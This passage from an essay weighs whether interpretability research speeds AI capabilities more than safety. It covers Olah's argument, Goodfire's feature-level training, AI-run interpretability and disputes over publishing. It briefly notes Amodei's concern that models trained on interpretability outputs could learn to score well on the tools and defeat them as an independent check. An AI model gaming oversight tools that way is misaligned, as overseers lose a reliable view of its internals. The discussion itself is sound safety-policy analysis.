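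If interpretability's effects on alignment and capabilities really are proportional, the record up to 2023 provides almost no evidence about the ratio between them. Interpretability contributed close to nothing to either, so a small ratio fits the record as well as a large one. Estimating the ratio would require waiting for tools that clearly help with alignment and then seeing how much they also improve capabilities.

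The record is also a poor guide to rare, large effects. Suppose researchers had published 100 substantial findings and none had led to a major capability gain. If each had an independent chance $q$ of doing so, the probability of seeing none would be

$$(1-q)^{100},$$

which is still about 5% when $q$ is 3%. A clean record of 100 findings is therefore compatible with about three major gains in the next 100, even if the tools get no better. Hobbhahn and Chan imagined a breakthrough in understanding superposition, the way networks pack more concepts into their activations than they have neurons, that would make transformers ten times cheaper to run. An equally large saving in training compute would be worth about two years of progress at threefold growth.

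Olah had earlier explained why he expected a safer order, in which understanding networks would bring significant benefits well before it sped up capabilities. He was leading an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, and he made the argument in a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post that tried to convey his way of thinking. He argued that design based on understanding would speed up capabilities only if it beat trial and error and automated architecture search, which are formidable competitors, and that it was far from doing so. He would have been more cautious if he had already seen signs of acceleration.

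Olah's prediction differs from proportionality. He expects the effect on capabilities to stay near zero until understanding works better than the alternatives, but the benefits to safety to start at once. The comparisons of interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning mostly support him on capabilities, since prompting and fine-tuning usually worked better.

His argument has two gaps. First, understanding can speed up trial and error without replacing it. An explanation that rules out half of the candidate designs halves the number of experiments, and the remaining ones may still produce a better model that nobody understands. Li and colleagues' training method works somewhat like this, because it uses attention patterns only to direct where an ordinary training procedure concentrates. Second, interpretability also has strong competitors in safety research. For near-term risk assessment,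 Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs testing a model's behaviour, and would treat interpretability as a long-term investment. If interpretability has to outperform behavioural tests before it improves safety, its safety benefits may also come late.

Researchers have since disagreed about how strong the tools will become. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Nanda, whose team works at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he no longer sees a path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team has moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems, and that it measures progress on proxy tasks. If he is right, the kind of understanding that Lucius thought most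 likely to transform capabilities may never arrive, though more modest tools could still have an effect.

Some researchers now pursue that effect deliberately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 research agenda by researchers from many laboratories and universities, lists better training and inference among the field's applications. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes replacing the usual "guess-and-check" of training, testing and adjusting. Goodfire wants to see what a model is about to learn from each example and keep only the parts its developers intend.

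Its illustration is a text that solves simple mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts makes a model better at mathematics and also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire scores the effect on each sparse autoencoder feature $k$ as

$$s_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,k}\,\langle d_k, g_t\rangle ,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $z_{t,k}$ is the feature's value at token $t$, $d_k$ is its direction among the activations and $g_t$ is the gradient there. The scores separate the mathematics from the pirate talk, and also bring out side effects such as more encouraging language. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. Goodfire reports that other algorithms do better, but so far they handle only fairly simple behaviours.

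Goodfire accepts that any such method must save at least as much computation as it uses. If reading the features adds 20% to the computation in each training step, the method must cut the number of steps by at least a sixth. Goodfire's main evidence so far is Prasad and colleagues' use of probes as rewards. That work weakens one reassurance in the 2023 post, where Hobbhahn and Chan rated probes as fairly low-risk because they detect things and rarely lead to changes in training.

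How much interpretability contributes will depend partly on what developers allow. Amodei argues that they should be very hesitant to train production models on the output of interpretability tools, because a model might learn to score well on the tools and they would no longer work as an independent check. Goodfire suggests using some methods for training and different ones for testing, but admits that this is untried. Developers who follow Amodei's advice would give up some capability gains that were technically possible, and the record would understate what interpretability could have done.

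### AI-run research

AI agents make experiments easier to run, which strengthens the competitors Olah had in mind. They also make interpretation easier, and it may benefit more because it takes so much labour. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its 2024 models. Labelling them at one minute each would take a person 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, so Anthropic had an AI system do it. According to Amodei, researchers still found circuits largely by hand in 2025, and Anthropic was trying to automate that as well.

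If agents make labour cheaper, the balance could shift from training experiments towards studies of trained models. Suppose an experiment and a study each cost $2,000. The experiment takes $1,000 in computation and $1,000 in staff time, while the study takes $100 in computation and $1,900 in staff time. If agents cut the cost of labour tenfold, the experiment costs $1,100 and the study $290, so a team can run nearly four studies for the price of one experiment. The effect is stronger when large training runs cost more in computation.

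But agents do best when they have an exact score to improve, and explanations of a network have no such score. In 2026, Anthropic reported negative results from a test in which an AI agent used the output of interpretability tools to make predictions about a model. The output almost never included statements of cause and effect, so the agent had to work from correlations, often spread over thousands of tokens. Anthropic cautions that the test differs from practical use, because its researchers could get the right answers by running the model, whereas they normally use these tools when no such answers are available.

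Goodfire nevertheless expects agents that interpret models to become very strong, and wants to reserve them for thorough tests before release. For now, AI-run research probably favours trial and error, because agents can already run experiments with a clear score but have not yet shown that they can interpret networks reliably. That could change quickly if someone finds a good way to check explanations automatically.

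### The disagreement over publishing

The people Hobbhahn and Chan consulted drew very different conclusions about secrecy, though most agreed that interpretability had achieved little so far. Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, said that if it were up to him, he would build a large interpretability community that shared its work only among its members. They would promise not to use the results to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use them wisely. He too doubted that the field was close to any dangerous insight, but he worried that a field successful enough to matter for safety would come across serious capability improvements first.

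Lucius wanted researchers to arrange confidentiality agreements, or at least informal promises, early, because they would have little time after a breakthrough. Richard Ngo thought it clearly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research and put the danger far down the list of things to worry about. Nanda thought direct effects on capabilities were worth checking for, but that trying to predict indirect ones would paralyse people. He worried more about which projects people chose, since one too harmful to publish was probably the wrong one to do. Casper made a similar point.

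*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a later and more pessimistic blog post, compares interpretability to the American space programme, which at its peak took 4.4% of the federal budget and developed technology similar to that of nuclear missiles. It argues that companies could use a partial view of their models' internals to notice inefficiencies and build more powerful models. As evidence, it cites a remark by Hyena's inventors that designs like theirs might form the basis of efficient large models, but the remark shows only what they hoped for. The post's author later stood by the main argument but acknowledged other reasons for interpretability's popularity, such as that it trains people for ordinary machine-learning jobs.

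The counterfactual calculation also applies to secrecy. Withholding a finding delays its use by others only until someone rediscovers it. With ten groups at work, as in the earlier example, the delay would be about half a year, and safety researchers who weren't told would go without the finding for the same time. The delay is longer when a finding is unusual and few people are looking for it, but the effects of such findings are also the hardest to judge in advance. Hobbhahn and Chan advise showing them to a few trusted people first, which has little downside compared with publishing immediately, because the researcher can still make the irreversible decision to publish later.
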